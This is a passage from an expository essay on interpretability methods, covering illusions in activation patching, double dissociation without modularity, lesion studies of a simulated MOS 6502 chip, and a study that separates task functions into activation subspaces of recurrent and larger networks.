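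MLP layers are especially prone to this illusion because they have many more neurons than outputs, so many directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. On the names task in GPT-2 small, a gradient-based search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The same search found another direction for this information that passed further tests of its role in the network. Makelov and colleagues consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, and recommend checking a direction against other evidence about the circuit.

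They also proved that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of edit ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant path, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts at layers where tracing found little effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion is too broad because explanations that most researchers would accept can also be split into a disconnected and a dormant part. In their view, the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The two sides disagree about which cases count as illusions, but not about the arithmetic above. If patching part of a component changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the difference needs further explanation. For example, the component might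 contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the partial patch changing only one of them.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used a stricter test of location than a single lesion, called double dissociation. If damage to one region impairs reading but not arithmetic, reading might just be the harder task, so any damage would affect it first. Double dissociation also requires that damage elsewhere impair arithmetic but not reading, because a difference in difficulty can't produce both patterns.

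This still doesn't show that the network has a separate module for each task. David Plaut showed why in a 1995 paper, "Double Dissociation Without Modularity", using one of the networks that he and Shallice had built to model deep dyslexia. The network reads every word through its meaning, and no part of it handles only concrete words or only abstract ones. Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more. Severe damage to the connections that help the network settle into a stable meaning harmed concrete words more, because concrete words have richer meanings and rely more on this process. Plaut also found that comparing two single lesions can produce a dissociation by chance, because random lesions vary so much in their effects.

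Residual function can produce a double dissociation between two components that do the same work in the intact network. Suppose attention heads A and B each contribute to both arithmetic and reading, but the network has a backup for A only on arithmetic and a backup for B only on reading. Removing A then impairs only reading, and removing B impairs only arithmetic. Freezing the backups so that they can't compensate would reveal the heads' shared role, because removing either head would then impair both tasks.

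Jonas and Kording tested lesion methods on a system whose workings engineers already understood. In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in several early home computers and game consoles, and removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some removals stopped only one of the games. The transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. One game happened to need an operation that the others could do without, at least during the short period tested. A researcher who inferred function from the removals alone might wrongly call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor".

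The lesion results correctly identified which games would fail, but they were misleading about function because games are the wrong categories for describing what a transistor does. The same can happen with a language model if a researcher sorts components by task and the model reuses general operations across tasks, as Li and Subramani's results suggest.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

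The opposite mistake is also possible, because two functions may use the same neurons and still be separable if each depends on a different combination of their activity. Saha, Bergen and Khosla looked for such combinations in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (preprint, October 2026). They transformed a network's activations into new coordinates and divided these into three subspaces, one for each of two functions and a residual one for everything else. They tried three kinds of transformation, from the strictest to the most flexible: sorting the neurons into groups, rotating the activation space, and applying a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space.

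The main test used small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Each network had 256 units and was trained on 11 tasks. For two tasks with no computation in common, each task's subspace was removed at every step. The selective and unwanted damage were then combined into an index of double dissociation, where 0 means no dissociation. The comparison was between networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh.

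| How the functions are separated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Removing subspaces from the tanh network shows that the two tasks can be separated to a fair degree, but a researcher who removed neurons instead would conclude that they can't be separated.

A flexible enough search might produce a dissociation in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls on networks trained for a second experiment. These networks receive noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal indicating which of the two to report. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share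 computations never scored above 0.052. The search therefore doesn't produce a dissociation in every case.

They also found single directions that explained about 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion evidence and 76% for the colour evidence. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, leaving almost complete residual function, while removing subspaces of 15 dimensions produced a clear loss. The single directions carried information about the evidence, but the decision depended on a larger part of the activation space.

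The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace were. Using groups of neurons instead of subspaces gave a ratio of only 1.1. But they didn't remove the subspaces and measure the models' behaviour, so the results show that the information is separable, not that the models use it separately.

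Plaut's objection applies here too. Saha and colleagues define a network as modular if it has a double dissociation between subspaces, whereas Plaut used "module" for a component dedicated to one function. His network might count as modular under their definition, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

The residual subspace may contain variables irrelevant to both functions, computations that both share, or redundant copies of task information. Saha and colleagues tested these possibilities by removing each subspace from the motion and colour networks. Each decision has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

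| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the residual subspace harmed both tasks about equally, so it contains more than irrelevant variation. Saha and colleagues conclude that its information is shared or redundant. The table gives some reason to think it is shared. If the residual subspace held a usable copy of the motion computation, the networks should have kept some of their accuracy on motion after losing the motion subspace, but their accuracy fell to about chance. The harm could also come from general disruption, because the residual subspace has the remaining 226 dimensions, compared with 15 for each function. Removing it in smaller pieces would show whether the loss comes from a few directions that both tasks need or builds up gradually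 with the amount removed.
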